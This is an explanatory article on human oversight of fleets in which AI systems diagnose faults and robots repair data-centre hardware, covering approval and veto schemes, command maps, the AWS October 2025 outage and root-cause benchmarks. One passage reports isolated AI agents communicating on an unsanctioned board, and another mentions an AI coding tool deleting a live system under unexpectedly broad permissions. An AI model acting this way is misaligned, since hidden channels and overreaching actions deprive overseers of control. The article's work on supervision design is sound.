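# Human oversight of fleets in which AI systems direct other machines

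## What these fleets do and how people can be involved

Human oversight of a machine fleet means the arrangements through which people approve, watch, stop or undo what the machines do. In some fleets, an AI system judges that a machine is faulty, and other machines then restart, repair, isolate or replace it. Cloud companies have long used software to restart failing servers or take them out of service. In data centres, robots are starting to do the physical work, such as unplugging and replugging network parts. Robotaxi fleets, whose driverless cars rely on remote staff when they get stuck, have many of the same problems. One machine's output triggers another machine's action, often before anyone can check it, and somebody has to decide at what point a person should be involved.

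### One repair from start to finish

A data centre is a building full of servers connected by network links. Longer links use optical fibre, with an optical transceiver at each end, a small plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back again. Sometimes a link starts flapping, which means it carries traffic normally for a while, drops a lot of data, then recovers. The network resends the lost data, so users notice only that some requests take much longer than usual. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, a paper from Microsoft's research arm, identify dirt on the end of the fibre as a common cause. The dirt can make a link flap or fail outright, and the effect can come and go with temperature, humidity and vibration.

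Monitoring software picks up the losses and reports the link as faulty. Software then chooses a repair, which for a first report is usually to reseat the transceiver. A robot moves to the rack, finds the right port among dozens, works its gripper between the neighbouring cables, pulls the transceiver out, waits a few seconds and pushes it back in. Hong and colleagues call this "surprisingly effective". Pulling the module out forces it to reboot fully, and pushing it back in can restore a poor electrical contact, since even gold contacts corrode. The network then tests the link again, and the repair is finished if data gets through cleanly.

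That repair has four steps. Diagnosing means concluding that a machine is faulty and working out what is wrong with it. Deciding means choosing an action, or choosing to take none. Acting means carrying out the chosen action. Verifying means checking afterwards whether the fault has gone and whether the action caused a new one.

It also has three machine roles. The diagnosing system is the AI system that decides whether a machine is faulty and what is wrong with it. The acting machine is the robot or software agent that does the repair, restart, isolation or replacement. The target machine is the one it acts on, here a network switch (a box that directs traffic between links) with the transceiver plugged into it. One machine can fill all three roles, as when a server detects its own fault and restarts itself. In a hall with repair robots, the machine for each role could come from a different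 supplier.

Verifying is harder than it looks. A flapping link works much of the time, so a test one minute after the repair can easily pass with the dirt still in place. Microsoft's data centres get round this by keeping count. If the same link produces another ticket (a repair order) within a certain time, the technician moves on to a more drastic repair. Hong and colleagues give the order:

1. Reseat the transceiver.
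2. Clean the transceiver and the end of the fibre, if the two come apart.
3. Replace the transceivers and ultimately the cable, which usually means laying new fibre in the trunks beside and above the racks.
4. Replace the network card, the line card (a module inside a large switch) or the whole switch.

The repairs get more expensive and more disruptive down the list. A link moves to the next repair whenever the last one didn't hold, even if nobody understands the cause any better. This is sensible when the cause of a fault is hard to pin down, which Hong and colleagues say is often the case in networks. But if no person intervenes, a false fault report that keeps coming back could lead robots from a nearly harmless reseat to removing a healthy switch.

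### Three ways to involve a person

The same flapping link shows how the possible arrangements differ. All of them depend on a supervisor, a person with the authority and the means to approve, refuse, stop or reverse the fleet's actions. Someone who can only look at a dashboard isn't a supervisor in this sense.

Under prior approval, no action starts until a person agrees to it. For example, when the diagnosing system reports a flapping link, the supervisor sees a proposal to reseat the link's transceiver, and the robot waits for approval. If the supervisor is away, the link keeps flapping.

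Under monitoring with veto, the robot sets off straight away and the supervisor can stop it. If the supervisor is absent or overloaded, the repair goes ahead unexamined, whereas under prior approval the work would pile up.

A veto also depends on timing in a way that approval doesn't. Once the gripper has hold of the transceiver, a reseat takes seconds, and stopping the robot while the transceiver is out of its socket turns a flapping link into a dead one. The veto is therefore useful mainly while the robot is still on its way to the rack. When software performs a restart, there is no travel time, so the window for a veto can be close to zero.

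In operation without a person, nobody approves or watches the individual repair. People still write the rules beforehand and may read the logs afterwards, but by then the transceiver has already been removed and reinserted.

Writers on automation often call these arrangements human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. The labels are easy to remember, but it is a bit too easy to claim one without showing that it fits. People also tend to apply one label to a whole system, when the level of human involvement should be chosen for each action. A single fleet could reseat transceivers without a person, clean them while a person monitors and can veto the work, and replace a switch only after a person approves.

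Manual repair includes a check that nobody had to design. In most data centres, software detects the fault and creates a ticket, and a technician walks to the rack. The technician can notice that the ticket names the wrong port, or that the real problem is a loose cable nearby, and can go back and ask. If a robot replaces the technician, that check disappears unless someone builds another.

### Microsoft's levels and its case for automation

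Hong and colleagues took the Society of Automotive Engineers' six-level scale for self-driving cars and adapted it into five levels for data centres:

- Level 0, no automation: skilled technicians do everything by hand.
- Level 1, operator assistance: technicians operate automated devices.
- Level 2, partial automation: machines do specialised tasks by themselves under human supervision, or a person controls them remotely.
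- Level 3, high automation: machines do whole tasks from end to end with limited human supervision.
- Level 4, full automation: machines do every repair in the data centre without human supervision.

The scale is much more useful for describing how much of the physical work machines do than for judging oversight. Level 2 covers both a robot that works by itself while someone watches and a robot that someone steers remotely, which leave people with very different amounts of control. The "limited human supervision" of Level 3 could mean that someone approves every job in advance or that one person glances at a wall of screens, so a buyer can't learn who can stop what from a vendor's claim that a product is Level 3. The levels also take little account of diagnosis. A Level 0 hall, where people do all the repairs, can still have software that finds all the faults.

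Hong and colleagues imagine Level 4 halls that engineers design for density and energy efficiency instead of human access, with people overseeing the work from elsewhere on the site. Such halls might well be cheaper to run, but a hall that people can't comfortably enter also lacks the fallback of sending in a technician to make repairs by hand.

In 2024 Microsoft was far from full self-maintenance, which Hong and colleagues placed many years away. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, described both maintenance robots in their paper as prototypes. The first was an arm with a slim gripper and a vision system, which could find a transceiver in a tangle of cables and reseat, plug or unplug it. The other was a cleaning unit. A technician or the arm plugs in a transceiver with its cable attached, and the unit separates the two, photographs the ends of the fibres, cleans whatever fails inspection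 and reconnects them. A link that carries 800 gigabits per second uses eight fibres inside one cable, and each needs its own inspection. The unit inspected eight in under 30 seconds, which Hong and colleagues say is quicker than a well-trained person, and the whole operation with both robots took a few minutes.

When the cleaning unit couldn't confirm that a part was clean, it called for human help. Such calls are often a safe default, but they only work if somebody is free to answer, and they can come all at once, as they did from Waymo's robotaxis during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

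*Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments*, a 2025 follow-up by Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, describes how the arm works around surrounding cables. A switch can hold up to 96 transceivers, and a rack can hold many switches, so there may be hundreds of fragile cables in front of the one the robot needs to reach. The robot photographs the scene with two cameras and builds a three-dimensional model of it. A neural network marks five points on the transceiver's pull tab, the strip that a technician would tug, and other software traces the cables around it. A search program then looks for a short path for the gripper. Unlike most robot planners, which treat every object as something to avoid, this one allows the gripper to push cables aside, within limits, because otherwise it would often have no way in.

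In the method of Sarantopoulos and colleagues, the robot may close its gripper once the tip is within one millimetre of its goal and the only cable above the gripper is the one attached to the target transceiver. Otherwise the gripper could seize a neighbour's cable and damage it. The robot checks the cable condition when the gripper is in place but still open, so a supervisor or an independent check could stop the job at that point. The researchers concentrated on moderate clutter, with a single row of cables and some free space between them, but real racks can be much more cluttered.

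Microsoft's main argument for using robots is speed. Microsoft Research's project page, *Future AI Infrastructure*, puts manual service at "many hours to days". Hong and colleagues say it usually takes days, or hours in urgent cases, and believe robots could cut this to minutes. The delay is expensive in the large clusters of processors that run AI models, where a single failed link can take a significant fraction of the cluster offline and a spare for every link would cost too much.

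The claim about minutes is a projection, but a believable one. Cleaning a connector doesn't take a technician two days, so most of the delay is presumably spent waiting for the ticket to reach the front of the queue and for someone to walk over. A robot stationed in the same row of racks would avoid most of that wait.

Prior approval brings back some of the waiting, so oversight conflicts with the business case. If the robot needs five minutes and the supervisor takes an hour to answer, the repair takes 65 minutes. That's thirteen times as long as the robot alone would need, but still far less than two days. Most of the time saved therefore remains, provided that someone answers within the hour and there are enough people to handle the requests.

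Microsoft also argues that robots can disturb neighbouring cables less than technicians do. When technicians move cables to reach a component, they can make neighbouring links lose data, so one repair causes further faults. Hong and colleagues designed their gripper to touch as little as possible and to press only on the transceiver. They add that a robot's control software can report in advance which cables the robot will touch, so that other software can move traffic off them first, which isn't possible when a person does the repair. They acknowledge that robots won't eliminate the problem, and they give no measured comparison of how often people and robots disturb a neighbouring link. For now the argument rests on good design reasoning, and an operator who wants to rely on it should ask for that comparison.

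The 2024 prototypes could act, and the cleaning unit could verify its own cleaning, but they were not connected to the rest of the chain. Hong and colleagues named integration with the company's service software as the next step. Having a diagnosing system send out a robot by itself, which is what makes oversight difficult, was still a plan.

### Where deployment stands in 2026

Meta is testing machines from three suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarised WIRED's August 2026 interviews with current and former Meta workers. At the company's campus in Altoona, Iowa, two dual-armed robots from Watney Robotics have worked on network cabling since June 2025. They are slower than human technicians and operate under supervision. Meta is also testing an arm from Kinova that cuts and restores power to servers. At the Prometheus data centre in New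 Albany, Ohio, machines from ABB reseat components.

The simplest device in the trials is a mechanical finger that presses the power button on a Mac Mini or similar computer. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* treats it as already in use. According to Infobae's *Meta estaría probando robots para reparar servidores y conectar cables* (2026), the finger presses the button when a person elsewhere orders it to, so a human still makes the decision. TechRepublic's account of the other trials also describes no AI system that sends out a robot based on its own diagnosis.

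Meta's inventory robots, which belong to an older programme and already operate at several sites alongside robots that move whole racks, can have trouble with corners and loose cables. Workers have to move some of the robots between buildings by hand. The inventory robots' cameras see only in shades of grey, so they can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. A robot with this limitation would be less useful for a second opinion on a diagnosis, because the light on the front of a machine is the first thing a human technician would look at. Meta has also acknowledged internally that robots can't handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are among the machines that AI data centres now install.

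A Meta worker told WIRED that a cable-swapping system, if it succeeded, could eventually remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. TechRadar's summary turned this into robots replacing 80% of data centre technicians, which is a much bigger claim. Both figures come from one worker's guess about a system that doesn't yet work at human speed. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

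Robots have regular work in data centres, though not in repair. Fortune (2026) reported in March that four-legged robots patrol large sites as guards. Patrolling is far easier to oversee than repair because a robot that only looks at servers can't unplug them.

The physical fleets are in supervised trials, at around Level 2, and there is hardly any public record of their failures. Anyone designing oversight for them therefore has to draw on experience with fleets that already run at scale, namely cloud automation and robotaxis.

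### Robots that repair robots

Repair robots also break down, and someone has to repair them. Hong and colleagues want to avoid a future in which today's data centre technicians simply become robot technicians, and they build their robots from common parts partly to make them easier to maintain. Other researchers have asked whether the robots could maintain each other.

*Theory of Self-maintaining Robots* (Shi, 2021), a University of Sheffield thesis, sets out design principles for teams of mobile robots that diagnose and replace one another's failed modules. The robots are meant for places where it is a bad idea to send people, such as nuclear disposal sites, where radioactive contamination also makes it undesirable to bring a robot out for maintenance. The thesis works out which spare modules to carry and how to divide repair jobs among the team. It presents a theory and a reliability model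 but does not describe a team in operation.

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, built physical robots from identical bars, each 28 centimetres long, which can lengthen by about half and join at the ends by magnets. On a purpose-built course, six separate bars assembled themselves in stages into a tetrahedron, which then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick. In other demonstrations, a robot shed a dead bar and replaced it with one it found on the ground, and one robot helped a flat arrangement of bars fold up into a tetrahedron. "Metabolism" here means taking in parts from the surroundings or from other robots.

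In every physical experiment, a human operator controlled the bars from a keyboard, either with direct commands or by starting scripts that ran without feedback. The operator therefore diagnosed problems and decided what to do, and the robots did the physical work. The experiments show that machines can physically rebuild one another, but they offer no evidence yet about a fleet that decides for itself which of its members to take apart.

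If such fleets do arrive, the robots that make repairs will be the same kind of machine as the robots they repair, unlike in a data hall with separate repair robots. A robot that repairs others may later need repair itself, and one with an undetected fault could be repairing another robot.

### An invented data hall

Arguments about oversight quickly become vague without numbers, and operators publish few, so this example uses made-up figures for an imaginary data hall. The hall has 50,000 network links, and a diagnosing system checks each one once a day. On a given day, 100 links, or one in 500, are truly faulty. The hall's robots can reseat or clean a transceiver and replace a cable or switch. They are more capable than Microsoft's 2024 prototypes, which did not lay new fibre.

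The four repairs differ greatly in how much disruption a mistake would cause. A needless reseat interrupts one healthy link for a few seconds and may jostle its neighbours. A needless switch replacement cuts off every link plugged into that switch, which could be 96 links for switches of the size Sarantopoulos and colleagues describe.

Suppose the invented hall runs on prior approval, the diagnosing system reports only the 100 faulty links, and each needs a single repair. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that's one request every 14.4 minutes. A person could read each request properly at that rate, although someone would have to work overnight. This is the best case, because the system also runs 49,900 checks a day on healthy links, and any of them could mistakenly send a robot to a healthy machine.

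## Mapping which system can command which machine

To stop a command, a supervisor must know where it comes from. The source isn't always obvious in a hall with repair robots, because the program that sends out the robots is rarely the only one that can take a switch out of use. A command map lists every system that can issue a command, the machines it can affect and the people who can revoke that power.

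### Drawing the map

A reviewer can start with one target machine, such as a network switch, and list every system that could restart it, cut its traffic or remove it. The reviewer can then list what else each of those systems can command. Working in both directions helps because people tend to know what their software is for but not everything it can affect.

Indirect commands belong on the map too. If one program writes a plan and another carries it out, both programs go on the map. So do clean-up jobs that delete old files, health checks that take machines out of service, and routines that replace a machine when its password expires. All three did damage in the AWS outage described below, though few engineers would call them commands.

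Here is a map for the invented hall, which now has 20 robots and some extra software, all equally invented.

| System that issues commands | Machines it can command | Permission it uses | What it can see of other commands | Who can revoke the permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing system | None directly; it sends repair orders to the scheduler | May open an order for any of the 50,000 links | Its own open orders | Hall supervisor |
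| Repair scheduler | All 20 robots | May order any of the four repairs | All robot jobs, but no software restarts | Hall supervisor |
| Repair robot | Any transceiver, cable or switch within its grasp | The current repair order | Its own job | Hall supervisor |
| Traffic software | Every switch | Network administrator's account | Traffic levels, but no robot jobs | Network team |
| Supplier's update software | Every switch of that make | Supplier's remote-maintenance account | Its own updates | The supplier, by phone |

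The scheduler, the traffic software and the supplier's software can each take a switch out of use without seeing the others' commands. If the traffic software moves traffic from switch A to switch B so that a robot can replace A, and the supplier's software then restarts B, up to 192 links go down (96 on each switch), even though every system did what its designers intended. The last column also has a problem, because the hall supervisor can't stop the supplier's restarts, which therefore have no supervisor on site.

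The permission column should come from the actual access settings, because design documents can be wrong. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, described a 13-hour outage in December 2025 after Kiro, an AI coding tool from Amazon's cloud business AWS, deleted and recreated a customer-facing system. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, not AI, and says the event was extremely limited and affected one service, Cost Explorer. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". Whether or not the AI was at fault, a map based on the product description would have shown narrower permissions than the real ones. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

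The people in the last column also need a way to use their power when the machine is misbehaving. Red Hat's *Fencing*, part of a manual for server clusters, covers fencing, which means cutting a faulty server off from the others. Its rule is that no fencing device should rely on its target working properly. A device that logs into the server and tells it to shut down may be acceptable for testing, but never for real use. Likewise, a robot's stop control shouldn't depend on the software driving the robot.

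### Central, federated and direct command

With central command, the scheduler sends every order and the robots carry them out. A supervisor can read the whole queue in one place and refuse an order before it leaves. This makes the queue a natural intervention point, a place between detection and completed action where a person or an independent device can halt or change what happens. An order that has already reached a robot is harder to stop, because a cancellation arrives only if the scheduler and the connection still work. A bad decision by the scheduler can also reach all 20 robots at once.

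In a federation, each robot applies its own rules and can refuse a request. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design. Robots advertise what they can do in a shared register. A delivery robot that meets a locked door looks up a robot that can open it and sends a request, which the second robot checks before acting. The rights to request an action, to carry it out and to override another robot's schedule are separate. Permission also doesn't pass down a chain. If robot A may ask B for something, and B may ask C, A still has no right to ask C.

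A supervisor of this federation can see requests in the shared layer and hold unusual ones for review, or intervene at an individual robot. But withdrawing a robot's permission takes effect only at its next request, so a robot halfway through removing a switch would carry on. Robots can also keep working if the shared layer fails, in which case a fleet-wide stop sent through that layer might never reach them.

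When robots command one another directly, no central point carries all the commands. Twenty robots form 190 possible pairs, and a supervisor who wants to see every command needs records from all twenty robots. The supervisor can dependably stop a command only at the robot that would carry it out, for instance by cutting power to its motors. Designers could instead force all messages through a channel that records them and can block them, but that would require building most of a federation.

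### Who is at fault inside a robot

Qin and colleagues argue mainly against building each robot as a team of software agents, with separate agents for planning, action, communication and recovery that the rest of the fleet can contact individually. Built this way, the 20 robots would contain 80 agents, which form 3,160 possible pairs.

Suppose robot 7 pulls out a healthy transceiver. Another robot's communication agent may have passed on the request, robot 7's planning agent may have chosen the port, and its action agent may have acted without checking. Nobody can easily tell which agent was at fault, which one should start the recovery or whose rules applied. Oversight is also split, because a supervisor who thinks of robot 7 as one thing to question or stop has to trace the decision through several agents.

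The evidence comes from a simulation of messages and decisions, without physical robots. Qin and colleagues ran five tasks 20 times each under three designs, with a fleet of four simulated robots.

| Result in the simulation by Qin and colleagues | Federation | Central controller | Robots split into agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 93% | 94% | 84% |
| Decisions with one clear owner in the log | 94% | 69% | 53% |
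| Conflicts over authority per run | 1.04 | 3.79 | 8.11 |
| Failures resolved by the robot or a peer | 89% | 51% | 80% |
| Runs that needed the fleet supervisor | 14% | 32% | 19% |

The federation kept its lead in fleets of 8 and 16 robots. But the study's design largely determined the result on clear ownership. When the log listed the central controller as the source of a decision, the scoring usually didn't count it, because it treated the controller as a relay and a robot as the responsible party. Qin and colleagues accept that their architecture guarantees its high score on this measure. Many supervisors would be satisfied with a log entry that reads "scheduler ordered robot 7 to replace switch 12".

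The researchers also wrote both rival designs themselves, which they call the study's most important limitation, and their central controller was weak. In one task it gave the same robot two jobs at once, which caused a conflict in 85% of runs. Any ordinary dispatching program avoids this by tracking which robots are busy. The abstract also overstates one finding. It gives an effect size (the gap between two designs, measured against the spread between runs) of 4.88 for keeping recovery local, but the detailed results give 1.44 against the central controller and 0.48 against the split robots.

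A lower figure for human involvement is good news only if the robots were right to manage without the supervisor. In this design, a robot first tries to fix a failure itself, then asks another robot, then the fleet layer tries to reassign the job, and a person is called only after that. This order suits a jammed gripper much better than a wrong diagnosis, which could lead the robots through several needless repairs before anyone looked.

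There is a case for finer division, and Qin and colleagues set out much of it. Separate agents can plan and act at the same time, and they can negotiate over who takes which job. Engineers can isolate a fault inside a robot more precisely, perhaps by shutting down a bad vision module and leaving the rest running. Some jobs also don't suit an arrangement in which one robot asks and another acts. Two robots carrying a heavy object together must adjust their grip within milliseconds, which leaves no time for requests and acceptances. Qin and colleagues reply that a robot can contain any number of modules, provided that the fleet deals with it as one unit. That seems right for assigning responsibility, but the log should still record what the modules did so that engineers can work out what to fix.

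*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for central command. The study tested language-model agents in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with tasks such as web research, financial analysis and programming. When agents worked separately and the system only combined their results, errors grew 17.2-fold. With a central coordinator that checked the work, they grew 4.4-fold. Dividing the work improved performance by up to 80.8% on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

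A link repair looks more like the planning tasks, since whether to clean a transceiver depends on whether reseating it worked. Splitting one repair among several agents would therefore probably work poorly, although these results come from office work, which is very different from robotics. The results also don't contradict the case for federation, because Qin and colleagues mostly measured whether anyone can tell who decided, while Kim and colleagues measured how far mistakes spread. The invented hall could have a central scheduler that checks every order, robots that can refuse an unsafe order, and a log that names both the scheduler and the robot. Direct commands between robots would need a special reason, such as two robots having to lift one switch together.

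### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, AWS had an outage of more than fourteen hours in its Northern Virginia region. The systems involved were conventional automation that followed rules engineers had written, and no AI system diagnosed a fault or ordered a repair. The outage is still useful here because AWS explained in detail how several automatic systems with overlapping powers brought down a service that none of them was meant to harm.

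The disruption began with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. A program that wants to use DynamoDB looks up its name in DNS, the internet's address book, and receives the numerical address of a load balancer, which spreads requests over many servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of software that keep the DNS records up to date. A planner monitors the load balancers and writes plans for dividing traffic among them, and enactors put the plans into effect. Each region has three enactors in separate locations, all doing the same work, so that updates continue if one fails.

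The failure went like this:

1. One enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the plan in force.
2. The enactor then ran into long delays while updating several addresses. Meanwhile the planner kept producing newer plans.
3. A faster enactor applied one of the newest plans everywhere and started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At about the same moment, the delayed enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and wrote its old plan over the new one. It relied on the check from step 1, which was by then out of date.
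5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one. DynamoDB's name no longer led to any address.

Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later explained the delay in a talk, automatically transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The enactors take turns using a lock, and one that fails to get it waits and tries again. Normally they all lose some turns, but this time one enactor lost several in a row and fell far behind. The team had expected enactors to install slightly old plans now and then, and the system could cope with that, but nobody had imagined a plan this old.

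The enactors should have repaired the damage with their next update. However, every update also saved a pointer to the previous plan so that engineers could go back to it, and the software had to write both the update and the pointer or neither. Because the previous plan was gone, the pointer couldn't be saved, so every update failed and people had to step in.

Engineers identified the DNS problem at 12:38 a.m. Pacific time, 50 minutes after the failure. One alarm pointed to the cause, but it was among hundreds that took the team 15 minutes to sort through. Many of their recovery tools relied on the enactors, which had broken. The plans had long random identifiers instead of readable names, which slowed down the tired engineers. The team restored the records at 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes.

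Then the health checks made things worse. The database failure had also disrupted EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, and left a backlog of network settings. New servers went into service before their settings arrived, so they failed health checks although nothing was wrong with them, then passed, then failed again. Each failure took working capacity out of service, and the alternating results overloaded the checking system until it triggered automatic failover, which withdrew capacity from whole zones. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back and stopped the connection errors.

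Other repair automation also did harm. The failed checks led automation to terminate servers behind Lambda, which runs customers' code, when replacements were hard to start. Redshift, a data-analysis service, replaces servers whose credentials have expired. With EC2 impaired, no replacements were available, so customers couldn't query the affected clusters, and AWS didn't finish restoring them until 4:05 the next morning. A repair robot would make the same mistake if it removed a faulty switch without checking for a spare.

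AWS announced a "velocity control" for its network load balancers, which limits how much capacity a single balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger failover. Engineers had frozen the planner and enactors worldwide while they looked for the cause, since the same failure could have happened in any region. Existing addresses kept working during the freeze, but AWS couldn't add capacity in the usual way. By 28 October the corrected automation was running again in every region.

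### What carries over to fleets that AI directs

The AWS sequence needed several systems that could change the same record, a delay, and a check that came too early. A fleet in which an AI system chooses the repairs can have all of these. Even a clever diagnosis wouldn't help if the robot acted on it an hour after it stopped being true. The health checks are the closest parallel, because they were a simple diagnostic system that marked healthy machines as faulty when the fault was elsewhere, and other software acted on the result.

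*Surfing Complexity (2025)*, a blog about software failures, points out that every mechanism that contributed to the outage was there to improve reliability: several enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the way back to an earlier plan. Each looks sensible by itself, so reviewing them one at a time would probably have missed the problem. The flaw wasn't in the original design but came from small later changes, as AWS found when it modelled the system mathematically after the outage. A command map therefore needs redrawing whenever somebody changes the software, as well as when a new robot arrives.

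Afterwards, the investigators used Amazon's AI assistant, Q, to compare the mathematical model with the running code, and it helped to find the differences that mattered. When Q searched the logs for the start of the trouble, it mistakenly picked out a failure that the fault had caused after the outage began.

Engineers can't model a diagnostic AI system's judgement the way AWS modelled the enactors' rules. Even without understanding the AI, they can still list the commands it can send and check what happens if it sends the wrong one at the worst time.

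### Faults to look for on the map

Two systems acting on one machine are easy to spot because the machine appears in two rows. The usual remedy is a lock, which lets only one system work on the machine at a time. AWS's locks weren't enough, because an enactor could wait for its turn and then install an old plan. Locks also depend on communication. SUSE's *Configuring Node Fencing in a High Availability Cluster* describes "split-brain", in which a cluster of servers breaks into groups that can't detect each other. Each group may then act as if it were in charge. In the invented hall, a backup scheduler that lost contact with the main one could send a second robot to the same switch.

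Stale commands are a particular danger under prior approval. If a supervisor takes an hour to approve a repair, a technician may have fixed the link or moved the cable by the time the robot sets off. Each order should therefore carry an expiry time, and the robot should confirm the fault and the port again just before it touches anything. Microsoft's prototype arm could make this check when its gripper is in place but still open.

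Circular repair appears on the map as a loop of arrows. Server clusters have had this problem for years. Hawk Guide's *Configuring fencing* warns that two servers with bad settings can reboot each other repeatedly. Even two healthy servers can switch each other off if the connection between them fails, because each treats the other as dead. A contributor to ClusterLabs' *Questions regarding STONITH*, a mailing-list discussion, gives one server a 15-second head start so that only the other goes down. The invented hall could have a less obvious loop. If the diagnosing system runs on servers in the hall, a robot acting on its orders might remove the switch that connects the system to the network, leaving it unable to detect the mistake.

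A map of permissions shows only the channels that somebody meant to exist, so it won't show communication that no supervisor sees. About 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One practical test in a repair hall is to compare the robots' movements with the scheduler's log. If a robot sets off without a matching order, the command came through a channel that isn't on the map.

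## Checking a diagnosis before machines act on it

An order to replace switch 12 can come from the right scheduler, through the right channel, and still be a mistake because the switch is healthy. A command map can't show that, so someone has to check the diagnosis.

A diagnosis can cover whether anything is wrong, which machine is at fault and what would fix it. Suppose data keeps disappearing between switches A and B. Something is clearly wrong, but the fault could lie in either transceiver, in the fibre between them or in a port at either end. If the cause is dirt at B, a robot that reseats the transceiver at A disturbs a healthy part and leaves the fault in place. A system that identifies the right transceiver still has to choose between reseating, cleaning and replacing it. Software may be excellent at detecting faults but poor at locating them, so an operator should ask for separate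 test results for detecting faults, locating them and choosing repairs.

### Four ways to look for a fault

Threshold alarms are the simplest method. Software compares a reading, such as the number of lost packets, with a limit and raises an alarm when the reading crosses it. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) sets some of its limits at the value that 95% of the day's readings stay below. This suits the paper's purpose of picking out suspicious readings from a half-hour in which something is known to have failed. It would work badly as a daily alarm, since about 5% of readings lie above that value even on a day without faults. A fault that lasted all day would also push up the limit used to detect it. Fixed limits avoid both problems, but somebody has to choose them, and a limit that suits a busy link may be wrong for a quiet one.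 With either kind of limit, the alarm goes off where the symptom appears, which may be several machines away from the cause.

A learned anomaly detector learns from past records what normal operation looks like, then flags departures from it. Thierauf and Scheutz describe a simple version in *Self-Debugging Robots*. Engineers record a robot while it works properly and use regression to learn how closely its sensors usually agree. Such a detector can catch a fault that nobody thought to set a limit for, but it can also flag a new workload as a fault or miss a fault that was already present in the training records. Locating the fault is also hard. If a robot's wheel sensor measures more movement than its motion sensor does, either sensor may be broken, or the wheels may be slipping.

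An AI agent built on a language model can search the logs and measurements for the cause of a fault, which engineers call root-cause analysis. It then names a cause and often proposes a repair. Its typical mistake is to settle on the first anomaly that looks plausible, and a fluent explanation can make a weak diagnosis look thorough. *JustDiag!* (2026) therefore proposes making diagnosis more accountable by including in the output the evidence, the alternatives, any remaining contradictions, and whether the search ended with the case resolved or still uncertain.

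Robots can also observe one another, so a passing robot might see that another has stopped. This helps when the faulty machine's own sensors are unreliable. But a robot standing still in an aisle could be broken or just waiting for its next order, and the passing robot can't easily tell which. Identical robots also share weaknesses. Ten of Meta's greyscale inventory robots would all fail to distinguish a red light from a green one. Thierauf and Scheutz mention robots compensating for a damaged teammate, but only as future work.

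### How often AI finds the cause of a cloud failure

The best-known tests of AI root-cause analysis use cloud software. OpenRCA contains 335 real failures from a telecom system, a bank and a market system, according to *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026). IBM developed ITBench and worked with Artificial Analysis on *ITBench-AA* (2026), a version for comparing the newest models. AIOpsLab creates faults in running systems. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench with 56 new ones. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses frozen copies of faulty systems so that every AI agent can investigate the same evidence. All of these tests except OpenRCA use Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers.

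| Benchmark | Task | Sample | Scoring | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | Name the component, reason and time of one or two causes | 335 cases | Every requested item correct, with the time within a minute | 34% to 47%, depending on the system |
| ITBench-AA | Name everything that caused an incident, from saved records | 59 tasks, three runs each | Zero if any cause is missing, otherwise the share of named items that are real causes | 56.2% |
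| SREGym | Diagnose and fix a fault in a live system | 90 problems, three runs each | A checklist for the diagnosis, an automatic check of the live system for the fix | 72.6% diagnosed, 78.5% fixed, 60.7% both |
| Cloud-OpsBench | Name the faulty component and the type of fault | 754 cases | Both correct | 78% and 68% on its two applications |

The best model in the original OpenRCA tests solved only about 11% of cases, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). The much higher scores in the table come from RCAFlow, a 2026 system by Gao and colleagues. Gopal and Krishnan call them the strongest published before their own work. But RCAFlow had a knowledge base of rules for handling the faults in these particular systems. Without it, RCAFlow's scores fell to between 10% and 16%.

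Gopal and Krishnan tested such rules. They extracted the suspicious readings once, then gave them to the same model with different instructions. On 78 cases from one installation, the model solved 11 without rules. It solved 28 with rules that other software had extracted from an audit of its mistakes at a different installation, but only 15 with rules that a model wrote from just the names of the faults and measurements. A five-step reasoning procedure didn't seem to help. Scores were higher without it in every comparison, though the differences could be due to chance. For a repair hall, this suggests that telling the model how dirt or a bad port shows up in the local measurements helps more than telling it to reason carefully. The two installations had the same layout and kinds of fault, so a hall with different switches might need new rules.

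The best score on ITBench-AA was 47% at launch in May 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol has since reached 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' results page, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. The scoring penalises naming healthy machines as causes, a mistake that matters a lot when robots act on the answer. A system that always names the one true cause and one healthy machine scores 50%, and in a data hall it would send a robot to a healthy machine every time. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models which investigated too long tended to make this mistake by listing side effects of the fault as causes. In the launch results, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task (a turn is one round of running commands and reading the output) and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Short investigations aren't enough for a top score, since GPT-6 Astra now takes the fewest turns, about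 13, and isn't among the top three.

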